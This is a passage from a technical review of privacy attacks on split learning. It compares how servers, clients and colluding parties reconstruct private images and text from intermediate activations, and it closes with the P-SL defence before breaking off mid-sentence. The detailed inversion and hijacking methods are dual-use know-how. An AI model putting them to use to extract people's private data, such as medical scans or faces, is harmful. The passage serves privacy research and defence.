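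In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the attack recovered almost nothing when clients ran one to three of the model's transformer blocks and added no noise. The reconstructions scored between 0.051 and 0.069 on ROUGE-2, which measures overlap in two-word sequences, and between 0.003 and 0.016 on BLEU-4, which counts matching sequences of up to four words. The researchers concluded that keeping a few blocks on the client effectively mitigates the attack.

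Their attack may instead have been weak. With three blocks on the client, adding a little protective noise raised both scores, to 0.084 and 0.044. Noise should make reconstruction harder, so these increases probably reflect chance in an attack that was barely working. For comparison, they cite scores of 7.053 and 28.57 for FedBERT, an earlier system that leaves only the embedding and output layers on the client. Those figures appear to be on a scale from 0 to 100, and their own on a scale from 0 to 1. If so, the two systems' ROUGE-2 scores are close, and only BLEU-4 shows a clear benefit from the extra blocks.

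The server in this test also lacked the client-side weights, so it could not check its guesses. The attacker in *LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) sees the traffic at the cut layer and has either the publicly released version of the client's layers or the client's own fine-tuned version. With those weights, it recovered most of the text. The paper did not study collusion, but a colluding client in a system with weight sharing would have something very close to the fine-tuned version.

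They used GPT-2, a much smaller model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers, and passages of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) from Wikipedia. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker runs 32 public documents through its copy of the client's layers and fits a linear map from the outputs back to the tokens. This is the counterpart of $W^{-1}$ in the small example.
2. For each position in the victim's text, it applies the map to the smashed data and lists the 32 most likely tokens.
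3. It reads from left to right, runs candidate texts forward through its copy of the layers, and keeps the two whose outputs best match the smashed data.

Running candidates through the client's layers recovers many of the tokens that the linear map misses. In a separate experiment on the same body of text, with somewhat different settings, a linear map alone recovered 63% of tokens at the six-layer cut, while the full attack recovered 94%.

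A second version of the attack also uses the gradients that the server returns to the client during training. The model learns by predicting the next token, so the gradient at one position contains information about the token that follows. A colluding server has these gradients and could forward them with the smashed data. Politis and Pappas tested both versions on 256 passages and ten separately fine-tuned models. The table gives the percentage of tokens recovered, followed by the percentage of passages recovered without error.

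| Client's layers | Attacker's copy | Smashed data only | Smashed data and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Public | 97.39 / 43.13 | 98.29 / 55.51 |
| 3 | Fine-tuned | 97.81 / 51.41 | 98.72 / 66.13 |
| 6 | Public | 94.20 / 13.71 | 97.38 / 37.77 |
| 6 | Fine-tuned | 94.81 / 20.23 | 98.27 / 58.55 |

Small gains in per-token accuracy compound over a whole passage. If errors were independent, an attacker who recovers 94.2% of tokens would recover a 32-token passage perfectly about 15% of the time ($0.942^{32}$), close to the 13.71% measured. The last few per cent may matter to an attacker looking for an exact account number, but they add little for one who only wants to know what the passage is about.

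The fine-tuned copy helped less than expected, particularly when the attacker had only smashed data. According to Jin and colleagues, this is because fine-tuning changes the weights so little that an attacker can use the public pretrained model instead. A colluding client therefore contributes less here than in the image experiments, where clients train a new model whose weights nobody outside the system has. The copy was more useful to attacks that must closely match the smashed data. SipIt, an algorithm that looks for the one token whose output matches at each position, recovered 98.14% of tokens at the six-layer cut with the copy, up from 95.25% without it.

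These results come from a small model and short passages. Model size is unlikely to explain why Zhang and colleagues recovered so little, though, because Dong and colleagues' attack worked on an eight-billion-parameter model. Recovery also depends on the type of text. A linear map alone recovered every token of synthetic clinical notes written from templates, compared with 65% of tokens in computer code. Real clinical notes vary more than templates do, so Politis and Pappas do not treat the clinical-note result as a measure of leakage from medical records.

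*What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (2026), a companion study that reports the same GPT-2 experiment, specifies that the attackers probe the model after its weights have stopped changing. The fine-tuned copy therefore matched the victim's model exactly. A colluding client attacking partway through a training round would have a slightly outdated copy, and its results would probably fall between those for the public and fine-tuned versions.

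## When the server queries a colluding client's model

The server can also keep the victim's smashed data and do the reconstruction itself, using a client's model to learn how to invert the data. *UnSplit* (2021), which studies servers acting alone, points out that a server following the split learning protocol cannot query a client's model. A colluding client provides that access. *Practical Defences Against Model Inversion Attacks for Split Neural Networks* (Titcombe, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2021) described this arrangement a year before Pham and colleagues did. In that version, the client gives the server its model and a dataset, but the attack only runs inputs through the model and does not otherwise use its weights.

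### The inverse-network attack

In the attack by He and colleagues, the server sends samples of its choice through the colluding client's model, trains a decoder on the resulting pairs of samples and outputs by least squares, and applies the decoder to the victim's smashed data. They called the decoder an "inverse network".

The server doesn't need the weights $u_c$. It doesn't need the architecture either, since He and colleagues used a decoder whose design was unrelated to the network it inverted. A client can therefore collude without revealing either.

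With weight sharing, one decoder works against every client, so attacking many of them takes little extra time. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Ginver* that a trained decoder reconstructed 100 CIFAR-10 images in 0.68 seconds at the deepest cut they tested. He and colleagues' white-box method, which optimises each image separately, took 445.56 seconds. At those rates, the decoder would reconstruct 50,000 images in less than six minutes, while the white-box method would take about 62 hours.

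### How many queries the server needs

In the small example, where the client-side model multiplies a pair of numbers by $W$, the queries $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ return $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. These are the two columns of $W$, so two queries give the server the whole matrix without the client disclosing any weights.

A linear model with $d$ inputs needs $d$ queries of this kind, which is 784 for MNIST's greyscale handwritten digits (28 pixels on each side) and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Real networks need more because of their nonlinear steps. For any input, each ReLU either passes its value on or outputs zero, and the model acts as a different matrix for each combination. Twenty ReLUs allow up to $2^{20}$ combinations, or about a million, and a convolutional layer applies thousands of ReLUs. The server cannot query every combination, so it relies on the decoder to generalise from the samples it has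 seen.

More queries remove only part of the error. If $\bar{x}(z)$ is the average of all the inputs that produce the smashed data $z$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert D(z) - x \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert D(z) - \bar{x}(z) \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert x - \bar{x}(z) \rVert^2$$

The first term measures how far the decoder falls short of the best possible one, and it shrinks as the server collects more pairs. The second measures how much the inputs that produce the same smashed data differ from one another, and more queries don't change it. In *How Breakable Is Privacy*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) likewise count the attacker's remaining uncertainty about the input after seeing the smashed data among the factors that make inversion hard.

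For simple images, the first term becomes small quickly. Titcombe and colleagues attacked a digit classifier trained on MNIST and judged the reconstructions by eye. When the decoder was trained on 250 images, its reconstructions usually revealed which digit the victim had written, though the examples of 4 and 8 were unclear. With 1,250 images, they also showed many details of the individual handwriting. The largest decoder training set, 5,000 images, was an eighth the size of the classifier's, so a client could process that many queries in a fraction of one training epoch.

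How much detail the attacker needs depends on the data. In a cancer-detection system, recovering only the class would reveal a diagnosis. In a system that locates facial features, a reconstruction reveals little unless it shows the particular face.

The choice of samples matters as well as their number. When Titcombe and colleagues trained the decoder on 5,000 handwritten letters instead of digits, the reconstructed digits were blurrier but still readable, so the server needs only a rough idea of what the victim's data look like. Random noise was a much worse substitute in He and colleagues' tests on MNIST, where it lowered SSIM from 0.99 to 0.72 at the first layer, although it had worked perfectly at that layer on CIFAR-10. This is possibly because the 64 filters in the CIFAR-10 network's first layer preserve the image so fully that one inverse works for any input, while the smaller MNIST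 network leaves more detail for the decoder to fill in.

### Why queries can do better than known weights

He and colleagues also attacked the MNIST network when they knew its weights. The network has two convolutional layers, and they tested a split after each one. The table gives PSNR in decibels, followed by SSIM.

| Attack | Cut after first convolutional layer | Cut after second, with its ReLU |
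|---|---|---|
| Decoder trained on queries with similar digits | 40.72 / 0.99 | 20.81 / 0.80 |
| Decoder trained on queries with random noise | 14.76 / 0.72 | 7.72 / 0.43 |
| Known weights, image-by-image optimisation | 39.69 / 1.00 | 15.10 / 0.60 |
| Model copied through queries, then the same optimisation | 39.67 / 1.00 | 15.41 / 0.61 |

At the first cut, the decoder and the optimisation both recover the digits almost perfectly. At the second, the decoder does better, although it has less information about the model. Its typical pixel error is about 9% of the full range, compared with nearly 18% for the optimisation.

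The methods differ because only the decoder learns what digits usually look like. By the second cut, the network has pooled neighbouring values, so several different images can produce almost the same smashed data. The optimisation searches for any image that produces a match. In the journal version of their study, *Attacking and Protecting Data Privacy in Edge-Cloud Collaborative Inference Systems*, He, Zhang and Lee set the weight on total variation to zero for cuts before the first fully connected layer, so the attack didn't favour smooth images either. The decoder has trained on thousands of digits, so it tends to produce the kind of image that usually results in a given output.

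The small max-pooling example, where the input $(3, 5)$ produces only the number 11, shows the same effect. An optimiser that starts from $(1, 1)$ and follows the gradient ends at $(4.2, 2.6)$, which is the wrong input but also produces 11 and so matches the smashed data exactly. A decoder that has learned the pattern in the records can return $(3, 5)$ instead.

Two other rows of the table support this explanation. When the decoder was trained on noise, it lost its advantage at the second cut and scored below the optimisation. When He and colleagues used queries to build a copy of the client-side model and ran the optimisation on it, the scores were almost the same as with the real weights, so missing weights were not what limited the optimisation.

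An attacker with the weights can train the same decoder, so queries are no more valuable than weights. However, the comparison shows that a colluding client can help expose the victim's data by answering queries, without disclosing its model's weights.

### From one device to many clients

In He and colleagues' experiments, the server queried the same finished model that processed the victim's images. A colluding client can recreate those conditions after training, because weight sharing leaves it with the same final model as the victim.

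Titcombe and colleagues note that anyone who uses the finished network needs a copy of the client-side model, even if they took no part in training. The server could therefore look for an accomplice among all the network's users. The researchers tested the attack only on data sent after training, and they trained the decoder and the classifier on separate images.

During training, the client-side model changes with every update, so the server would have to repeat the first two phases or accept a growing mismatch. Titcombe and colleagues warn that an attack might therefore fail on smashed data from early rounds. The colluding client can help by running the server's samples through each old version of the model it has saved. The attackers can work at their own pace because they control the client-side model and don't need to send suspicious requests to a live system. If the server has stored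 the smashed data, it can attack that data long after the victim has left.

In 2023, researchers demonstrated this form of collusion on SplitFed, with a server that followed the protocol but worked with a colluding client. They trained a decoder that reconstructed private images pixel by pixel on four datasets, despite the noise SplitFed adds for differential privacy. The server did not have the original training data, so the attack included a way to supply samples for training the decoder. This is more direct evidence than the MNIST results, because the attack involved both a colluding client and split federated training.

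### Training a decoder without similar images

Yin and colleagues worked out another way to do without auxiliary data. In their attack, the server trains the decoder on smashed data it has already received, although it does not have the original images. It checks each reconstruction $\hat{x} = D(z_v)$ by running it through the client-side model and measuring how far the output is from the smashed data:

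$$d(\hat{x}) = \lVert f_{u_c}(\hat{x}) - z_v \rVert$$

To improve the decoder, the server needs to know how $d$ changes when the image changes. With the weights, it could compute this gradient directly. With only queries, it adds small random changes $\delta_i$ to the reconstruction, sends the $n$ altered images to the client and estimates the gradient from the results:

$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial \hat{x}} \approx \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i \, d(\hat{x} + \sigma\delta_i)$$

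Here $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes. Yin and colleagues used 50 altered images per estimate and penalised images that were not smooth. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on greyscale photographs of celebrities' faces. At a cut after the fourth layer, SSIM was above 0.8 on both. He and colleagues' decoder scored 0.29 at a similar cut on CIFAR-10 when trained only on random noise. At the last convolutional layer, Yin and colleagues' reconstructions were hard to make out.

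The method uses many queries instead of auxiliary data. Yin and colleagues set aside 12% of CIFAR-10, or 7,200 images, for training the decoder. At 50 queries per image, one pass through them takes 360,000 queries. A service with a public query interface might notice that many requests, but a colluding client could answer them privately on its own machine, which makes the attack more practical.

Yin and colleagues queried the same client-side model that had produced the smashed data. A colluding client's model would differ slightly from the victim's, so even a perfect reconstruction $\hat{x}$ would leave some distance between the colluder's output $f_{u_c}(\hat{x})$ and the victim's smashed data $z_v$. The decoder could then alter a correct image to reduce that distance. Weight sharing would keep this effect small.

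### Stronger decoders

Newer decoders avoid the blur that least squares causes by using generative models to produce a single plausible image.

*DIA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model as the decoder, which starts from random noise and removes it over 1,000 steps. The attacker queries the client-side model with 40,000 of its own images, adds noise to each image and trains the decoder to predict that noise from the noisy image and the smashed data. A second network feeds information from the smashed data into the decoder at several stages to keep the result close to the victim's image. Chen and colleagues used SSIM to compare this decoder with He and colleagues' on CIFAR-10.

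| Client-side model | Cut | He and colleagues' decoder | Diffusion decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | After layer 4 of 6 | 0.685 | 0.939 |
| Convolutional network | After layer 6 of 6 | 0.435 | 0.504 |
| ResNet-18 | After second group of layers | 0.638 | 0.841 |
| Small vision transformer | After block 9 of 12 | 0.531 | 0.955 |

The diffusion decoder gained most where the older decoder had left recoverable information unused. It gained little at the end of the convolutional network, probably because much of the detail was already gone. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, were easy to invert even after nine blocks. This may be because each block outputs as many values as it receives, while the convolutional network's output shrinks with depth.

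The attacker could also use images from outside CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues trained the decoder on Tiny-ImageNet, another set of photographs, after removing 35 categories that might overlap with CIFAR-10. At the layer 4 cut, the score fell only from 0.939 to 0.934.

Pretrained image generators have since reduced the number of queries needed. *What Your Features Reveal* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) builds a decoder, FIA-Flow, around Stable Diffusion, a publicly available generator. FIA-Flow first translates the smashed data into the compressed format that the generator uses for images, then corrects the result in a single step. The generator has already learned what photographs look like, so the queries are needed mainly to train the translation step.

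Ren and colleagues tested this attack on ImageNet photographs and ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier. They measured how often ResNet-50 correctly identified the main object in the reconstructed images. With 4,096 queries, the rate was 71.3% when the network was split after the first of its four stages, 69.8% after the third and 36.8% after the fourth. Even after the fourth stage, a decoder trained on only 128 queries reached 27.7%. A colluding client could process 128 queries in four ordinary training batches of 32 images.

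In November 2026, Perera, Merlos and colleagues improved on FIA-Flow in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*. Their decoder first estimates which parts of the image the smashed data leave uncertain, then uses the smashed data again at every step of generating the image. They trained it and several earlier decoders on the same 68,410 pairs and tested them all on five modern networks.

Their results also show that pixel-based scores can mislead. On one of the networks, ConvNeXt, FIA-Flow's generative step barely changed its PSNR, from 21.79 to 21.86. But the share of reconstructions that CLIP, a separate image-recognition model, classified the same way as the originals rose from 45.1% to 77.5%. Perera and colleagues' own decoder had a lower PSNR, 20.78, yet CLIP classified 80.6% of its reconstructions the same way as the originals. A defence that looks strong because it lowers PSNR may therefore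 still let an attacker see what a picture shows.

A realistic reconstruction can also contain invented details. The decoder has to generate whatever the smashed data do not determine, so a sharp face may belong to nobody in the dataset. Perera and colleagues' decoder can produce several images from the same smashed data, which an attacker could compare. Details that vary between images are probably invented, while those that stay the same are more likely to come from the victim, although the decoder could repeat a mistake.

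Chen, Ren, Perera and their colleagues all trained and tested their decoders on the same fixed client-side model. Applying a decoder to another client's model could introduce a different kind of error. If the models don't match, a least-squares decoder might produce visible blur or noise, but a generative decoder could produce a convincing picture of the wrong thing.

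## What a server or a client can do without collusion

A server acting alone can't query the client-side model or see its weights. In most server-only attacks, the server instead builds a stand-in for that model, trains a decoder on the stand-in's outputs and applies the decoder to the victim's smashed data. How much an accomplice helps therefore depends largely on how well the server can imitate the client-side model without one. Researchers have found much better ways to do this since 2019, so an accomplice is probably less useful now than the early experiments suggest.

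### Judging a stand-in by its classifications

In He and colleagues' query-free attack, the server judges its stand-in $f'$ only by whether it classifies images correctly when joined to the server's own layers $g_w$. The small example, where $W$ turns the victim's input $(3, 5)$ into $(11, 8)$, shows what can go wrong. Suppose the server-side model simply adds the two numbers it receives. For any input $(a, b)$, the whole network then outputs $3a + 2b$. Now swap the rows of $W$ to get a stand-in:

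$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This stand-in also produces $3a + 2b$ for every input, so more training data would never reveal a problem. But the only input that $W'$ maps to $(11, 8)$ is $(-3, 14)$, which is very different from the victim's input. A colluding client would give the server $W$ itself.

On MNIST, with similar digits and the right network structure, the query-free attack reached an SSIM of 0.91 after the first convolutional layer and 0.47 after the second. The decoder trained on queries reached 0.99 and 0.80, but the lack of query access explains only part of the gap. At the second cut, image-by-image optimisation reached only 0.60 even with the real weights, so a poor stand-in network explains only the drop from 0.60 to 0.47.

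On CIFAR-10, the stand-in was the main problem. After four layers, optimisation produced recognisable images with the real weights but not with the stand-in. A colluding client has only a close copy of the real weights, so it might help somewhat less than they did.

### Solving for the image and the weights together

The attack in *UnSplit* needs no auxiliary data. The server knows the architecture of the client-side model and starts with random weights $u'$ and a guessed image $\hat{x}$. It then alternates between two steps:

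1. Keep the weights fixed and adjust the image to reduce $\lVert f_{u'}(\hat{x}) - z_v \rVert^2$, with a penalty on images that are not smooth.
2. Keep the image fixed and adjust the weights to reduce the same distance.

Alternating worked better than changing both at once. Each image took between one and five minutes on a personal computer.

When both the weights and the image are unknown, too many combinations of the two fit the smashed data. In the small example, a client-side model that changes nothing and an input of $(11, 8)$ would fit perfectly, as would any other invertible matrix with its own matching input. Convolutional layers and the smoothness penalty rule out many wrong combinations, and the attack produced recognisable digits and clothes when the client ran few layers.

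It did much worse on larger networks. In *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2025), Zhu, Luo and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 with two 20-layer networks and could not recognise the results at any of four cuts. At the deepest cut, it also added almost two hours to each training step.

*UnSplit* also contains one of the few direct measurements of how much query access helps an attacker. It reports how many queries He and colleagues' decoder needed to match the server-only attack's PSNR. With the split after one layer, the decoder needed 12 queries for MNIST, 17 for Fashion-MNIST and 42 for CIFAR-10. With the split after four layers, it needed between 70 and 76. A colluding client could process 76 images in three training batches of 32, so even very slight help from a client would make this server-only attack unnecessary. Later server-only attacks are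 harder to match in this way.

### Learning from the server's own layers

The server-side model trains on the victim's data, so its weights contain information about that data. *PCAT* (Gao and Zhang, 2023) uses this information to train a better stand-in for the client's model, called a pseudo-client. At each training step, the server picks some of its own samples with the same labels as the victim's batch. It runs them through the pseudo-client and then through the current server-side model, and uses the resulting error to update only the pseudo-client. The server-side model learns only from the victim's batch, so the victim receives the same gradients it would from an honest server.

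Doing this throughout training helps because the stand-in follows the server-side model as it develops. With five MNIST samples per class, the stand-in and the server-side model together classified 96.89% of test digits correctly. A stand-in trained only against the finished server-side model reached 91.67%, and a complete network trained on the same samples reached 63.38%. Matching the labels also reduced the gap in accuracy between the stand-in and the real client-side model on CIFAR-10, from 9.06 percentage points to 6.01.

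To reconstruct images, the server trains a decoder on the stand-in's outputs. It then adjusts each reconstruction until the stand-in's output for it is close to the victim's smashed data. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this recovered images from a class missing from the server's own samples.

The attack needs labelled samples for the same task, numbering 0.1–5% of the private training set. In many of the tests, these samples came from the private set itself, although a server acting alone would not normally have any of the victim's records. When Gao and Zhang used less similar images instead, the stand-in model became less accurate.

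Accuracy is also an incomplete test of a stand-in, as the swapped matrix shows. Zhu and colleagues found this problem when they ran PCAT with most of the network on the client. The decoder reconstructed the server's own images well but the victim's poorly.

### Making the stand-in's outputs look like the victim's

A server can use the smashed data to catch a bad stand-in. If both inputs in the small example are always positive, the first number in the victim's smashed data is always larger than the second, because $2a + b$ is greater than $a + b$. The stand-in with swapped rows always makes the first number smaller, so a server could reject it after a single batch.

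In larger networks, the server can use a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the victim's smashed data from the stand-in's outputs. The stand-in trains at the same time to make the two indistinguishable. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* uses this approach in an attack called FORA, which also trains the stand-in to reduce the difference between the averages of the two sets of outputs after a mathematical transformation. The server needs images of the same general kind as the victim's, but no labels or knowledge of the client's architecture. When training ends, the server trains a decoder on the stand-in and applies it to the smashed data saved from the last round.

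*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* tested three attacks on the same networks and cuts, so their results can be compared directly. The figures are SSIM scores, and the cuts run from shallow to deep. The tests on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, used different networks, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Data and cut | *UnSplit* | PCAT | FORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cut 1 | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.926 |
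| CIFAR-10, cut 2 | 0.101 | 0.642 | 0.830 |
| CIFAR-10, cut 3 | 0.104 | 0.291 | 0.622 |
| CIFAR-10, cut 4 | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.030 |
| CelebA, cut 1 | 0.137 | 0.333 | 0.485 |
| CelebA, cut 2 | 0.170 | 0.316 | 0.476 |
| CelebA, cut 3 | 0.156 | 0.164 | 0.191 |
| CelebA, cut 4 | 0.084 | 0.092 | 0.192 |

FORA did best in seven of the eight rows, although it used only images from other public collections, while PCAT had 5% of the private images for CIFAR-10 and 10% for CelebA. At the fourth cut, every attack scored below He and colleagues' threshold of 0.3 for a recognisable image.

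Matching the smashed data can also leave the server with a wrong stand-in. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are independent and have the same distribution. A stand-in with the columns of $W$ swapped then produces outputs with the same statistics as the victim's, but it decodes $(11, 8)$ as $(5, 3)$. This mistake would show up in the output of the server-side model, which would be $2a + 3b$ instead of $3a + 2b$. A server can therefore rule out more wrong stand-ins by checking both the classifications and the smashed data.

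Zhu and colleagues' attack, SDAR, does both. For the server's own images $x'$ with labels $y'$, the stand-in minimises

$$\ell\big(g_w(f'(x')),\, y'\big) + \lambda\, \ell_{d}\big(d(f'(x')),\, 1\big)$$

The first term is the classification error. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is large when the discriminator $d$ correctly classifies the outputs as coming from the stand-in. A second discriminator compares the decoder's reconstructions with real images and trains the decoder to produce realistic ones. The server also gives the decoder and both discriminators the labels it receives from the client.

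Zhu and colleagues tested SDAR on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, cut at level 7 so that 15 layers stayed on the client. The reconstructed images had a mean squared error of 0.0212 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, so the typical pixel was off by about 15% of the full range. PCAT's error was 0.0568 under the same conditions. Most of the improvement came from SDAR's discriminator for smashed data. Removing it raised the error to 0.0579, while removing the discriminator for images raised it only to 0.0234.

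The result depends on the network. On PlainNet-20, which lacks the shortcuts that carry information past some of ResNet-20's layers, SDAR's error at the same level was 0.0350. Wider layers made the attack more successful because the smashed data then contained more numbers for each image.

SDAR needs labelled images from classes that the client also has. In the main tests, the server had as many images as the client, which favours the attacker, but with 5% as many, the error on ResNet-20 rose only to 0.0297. When the stand-in had a different architecture from the client-side model, the error was 0.0258. Differences between clients had a larger effect, raising the error on Tiny ImageNet from 0.0300 with one client to 0.0419 when ten clients took turns, each with different classes.

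The attack also worked in the U-shaped variant, where the client keeps the labels. The server trains another stand-in for the client's last layers and randomly changes some of its own labels during training so that the stand-in doesn't memorise them. On CIFAR-10, SDAR inferred about 98% of the victim's labels and kept the reconstruction error below 0.025.

### Changing the victim's model instead

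All of these attacks leave the training unchanged. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, take the opposite approach and make the client-side model imitate one that the server can already invert. Their feature-space hijacking attack works as follows:

1. The server trains a simple encoder and a decoder on its own images, so that the decoder can undo the encoder.
2. It trains a discriminator to tell the encoder's outputs from the victim's smashed data.
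3. In place of the real gradients, it sends the client gradients that make the smashed data look more like the encoder's outputs.
4. When the two are hard to tell apart, it applies its decoder to the smashed data.

The server needs unlabelled images of the same general kind as the client's, but it doesn't need to know the client's architecture or even the task. Pasquini and colleagues reconstructed CelebA faces almost as well when the server trained on a different collection of faces as when it used CelebA's own validation images.

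Putting more layers on the client gave little protection. Across the four cuts tested, deeper client-side models took longer to hijack, but the final reconstruction errors were almost the same. Accurate reconstructions took about 1,000 training steps for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and about 3,000 for CelebA. An honest-but-curious server can use only the information the client-side model happens to preserve, whereas a hijacker can train the model to preserve more.

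A server that hijacks training gives up the task the clients wanted the network to learn, and clients can detect the altered gradients. A colluding server avoids both problems because its accomplice supplies the information it would otherwise have to get from the victim by hijacking. SDAR also avoids them, and in Zhu and colleagues' test at level 7, its reconstructions looked only slightly worse than those from hijacking. A server therefore now has less reason to risk an active attack.

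### What one client can do

A client acting alone never receives another client's smashed data, so it cannot invert that data to recover a particular record. It can still use the shared network to learn what a class looks like. Pasquini and colleagues adapted such an attack from federated learning. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which pairs an image generator with a network that evaluates its images. They described the attack for the U-shaped variant, where the client runs the last layers and computes the loss.

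The malicious client trains a generator and sends its images through the shared network as if they were ordinary training data. It sets the class it wants to learn about as the target, and the returning gradients show how to make each image fit that class better. But the server also updates its layers at every step, so the network would change to suit the generator's images.

To prevent this, the client multiplies the gradient it sends to the server by a tiny number, $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$. The server's update becomes negligible:

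$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\epsilon\,\nabla_w L$$

The gradient the server returns is also $\epsilon$ times its normal size, so the client divides it by $\epsilon$ before using it to train the generator. On alternate steps, the client gives its generated images a different label and lets the network learn from them normally. The network then has to learn finer differences between the generated images and real members of the class, which in turn improves the generator.

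Pasquini and colleagues ran the attack with ten honest clients and one malicious client for 10,000 steps. The generator produced convincing examples of the target classes on MNIST and on AT&T, a set of face photographs. Each AT&T class is one person, so a typical example shows what that person looks like, whereas a typical handwritten 3 from MNIST reveals almost nothing about whoever wrote the originals.

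Collusion changes far more for the client than for the server. A client acting alone has to submit false data and altered gradients, and it learns only about a class as a whole. If the server shares the victim's smashed data, the client can reconstruct individual images without interfering with training.

### How much an accomplice adds

The table compares the attacks by what they require and what they produce. It leaves out scores because the experiments used different data, networks and cut layers.

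| Attack | What the attacker uses | Auxiliary data | Change to training | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server alone, query-free stand-in | Smashed data and server-side model | Labelled, similar | None | Individual inputs |
| Server alone, *UnSplit* | Smashed data and client's architecture | None | None | Individual inputs, mainly from small networks |
| Server alone, PCAT | Smashed data and successive server-side models | Labelled, same task | None | Individual inputs |
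| Server alone, FORA | Smashed data | Unlabelled, same kind | None | Individual inputs |
| Server alone, SDAR | Smashed data and successive server-side models | Labelled, classes the victim has | None | Individual inputs |
| Server alone, hijacking | Smashed data and control of gradients | Unlabelled, same kind | False gradients | Individual inputs |
| Client alone, GAN | Shared network | None | False data and altered gradients | Typical examples of a class |
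| Client with the server's help | Victim's smashed data and its own client-side model | Its own data | None, but the server forwards smashed data | Individual inputs |
| Server with a client's help | Smashed data and query access | Similar data, or noise at some early cuts | None, but the client answers queries | Individual inputs |

Nobody appears to have compared SDAR or FORA with a collusion attack on the same network, data and cut. Pham and colleagues' collusion experiment produced near-perfect scores, but its client-side model had only two convolutional layers, and a good server-only attack might also do well against such a model. He and colleagues kept the network, data and cut the same in their comparisons, but they compared query access with a weak server-only attack. The benefit of collusion over the best current alternative is therefore unknown, though probably smaller than the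 2019 results suggest.

An accomplice would still help most when the server cannot find suitable images. On CelebA, FORA's SSIM at the second cut was 0.476 with faces from another public collection and 0.777 with faces from CelebA's own test set. On CIFAR-10, the same change raised SSIM only from 0.830 to 0.832. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* suggests that faces are more sensitive to how the pictures in each collection are selected and aligned. Medical scans from different machines could vary in similar ways, and a colluding hospital might have scans much closer to the victim's than any public ones.

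A client that gives the server its own images also gives it matching pairs, as in Zhang and colleagues' test on text, so the server needs no stand-in. If the clients' models differ too much for a decoder trained on those pairs to work on the victim, the server can still use the images to improve FORA or SDAR. That would be a borderline form of collusion, since the server could have run a weaker version of the attack alone.

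Colluders can also attack at any time with saved versions of the client-side model, whereas PCAT and SDAR build their stand-ins for that model while the network trains. When Gao and Zhang waited until the end of training to build PCAT's stand-in, it was less accurate.

### Language models leave less for an accomplice to do

When clients fine-tune a language model, the server often starts with a good copy of the client-side model, because the layers come from a pretrained model that the server's operator may own or that anyone can download. The server then has little need to imitate the client-side model or to find a client willing to share it.

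In the ordinary two-part arrangement, the server receives the labels, which are the text itself, so it doesn't need to invert the client's activations. The U-shaped variant keeps the labels on the client.

Even then, as Jin and colleagues explain, a server can often work out the labels. Call the client's first layers $f_A$, the server's middle layers $f_B$ and the client's last layers $f_C$. During normal training, the server receives $s_A = f_A(x)$ and computes $s_B = f_B(s_A)$. If it also has a copy of the last layers, it can compute

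$$f_C(s_B) = f_C(f_B(s_A))$$

The attack uses the model's predictions of each next token, exactly as the client would compute them. Successful fine-tuning makes these predictions more accurate, which also improves the attack. Withholding the fine-tuned weights does not prevent the attack, because the pretrained weights are usually close enough for it to work.

Predictions alone would probably miss an unusual name or an account number, because the preceding text may not indicate it. But the server can also work directly from $s_A$, which contains information about the token itself. Jin and colleagues describe BiSR, an earlier attack that combines $s_A$ with the gradients sent during training.

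Politis and Pappas's experiments on GPT-2 suggest that an attacker would gain little from an accomplice. Using the victim's fine-tuned layers instead of the public ones raised the share of recovered tokens by less than one percentage point, and mainly helped recover whole passages without error.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, the server recovered almost nothing from LLaMA2-7B, even with an accomplice's text. The main difference from Politis and Pappas's study is that the server didn't have the weights of the client's layers, which Politis and Pappas's attacker used to check its guesses.

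The studies differed in their models, texts and measures of success as well as in access to the weights, so comparing their scores cannot show exactly how much access to the weights mattered. But LLaMA2-7B is an open model, and a real server could download the layers that Zhang and colleagues' server lacked. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence that text is safe from an honest-but-curious server in a system built on public weights.

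The result is more relevant when the client-side weights are secret, for example because a group of hospitals pretrained its own model and never gave the first layers to the server. A colluding hospital could then give the server weights it can't get elsewhere. The same applies to the secret adapters in Jin and colleagues' defence, if several clients share one. Without such a secret, the server already has most of what it needs.

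## Defence by giving each client a different model

A colluding client is useful to the server mainly because its model is nearly the same as the victim's. P-SL (privacy-enhanced split learning), which Pham and colleagues proposed alongside their attack, removes that similarity by stopping clients from exchanging weights.

### How P-SL trains

Each client $i$ has its own weights $u_i$, while the server keeps a single set $w$ for everyone. One round runs as follows:

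1. Client 1 goes through all its data with the server in the usual way, which updates both $u_1$ and $w$.
2. Client 2 does the same, starting from its own earlier weights $u_2$ instead of client 1's.
3. The remaining clients follow in turn.

No client sends its weights to another client or to a fed server. With $N$ clients, training produces $N$ different networks, $g_w(f_{u_i}(x))$, which share only the server's layers.

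The clients still learn from one another indirectly, because the server-side model trains on everyone's smashed data. This training is harder than in ordinary split learning, since the same picture produces different numbers at different clients. Pham and colleagues argue, without a formal proof, that training settles once the client-side models stop changing much, because the server-side model then receives stable inputs. They also note that accuracy tends to fall when clients run more layers, which take longer to settle. P-SL may therefore not combine well with running more layers on the client, which is otherwise one of the simplest ways to make inversion harder.

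### Decoding with the wrong matrix

In the small example, the victim's matrix $W$ turns $(3, 5)$ into $(11, 8)$. Suppose the colluding client has trained separately and its matrix is

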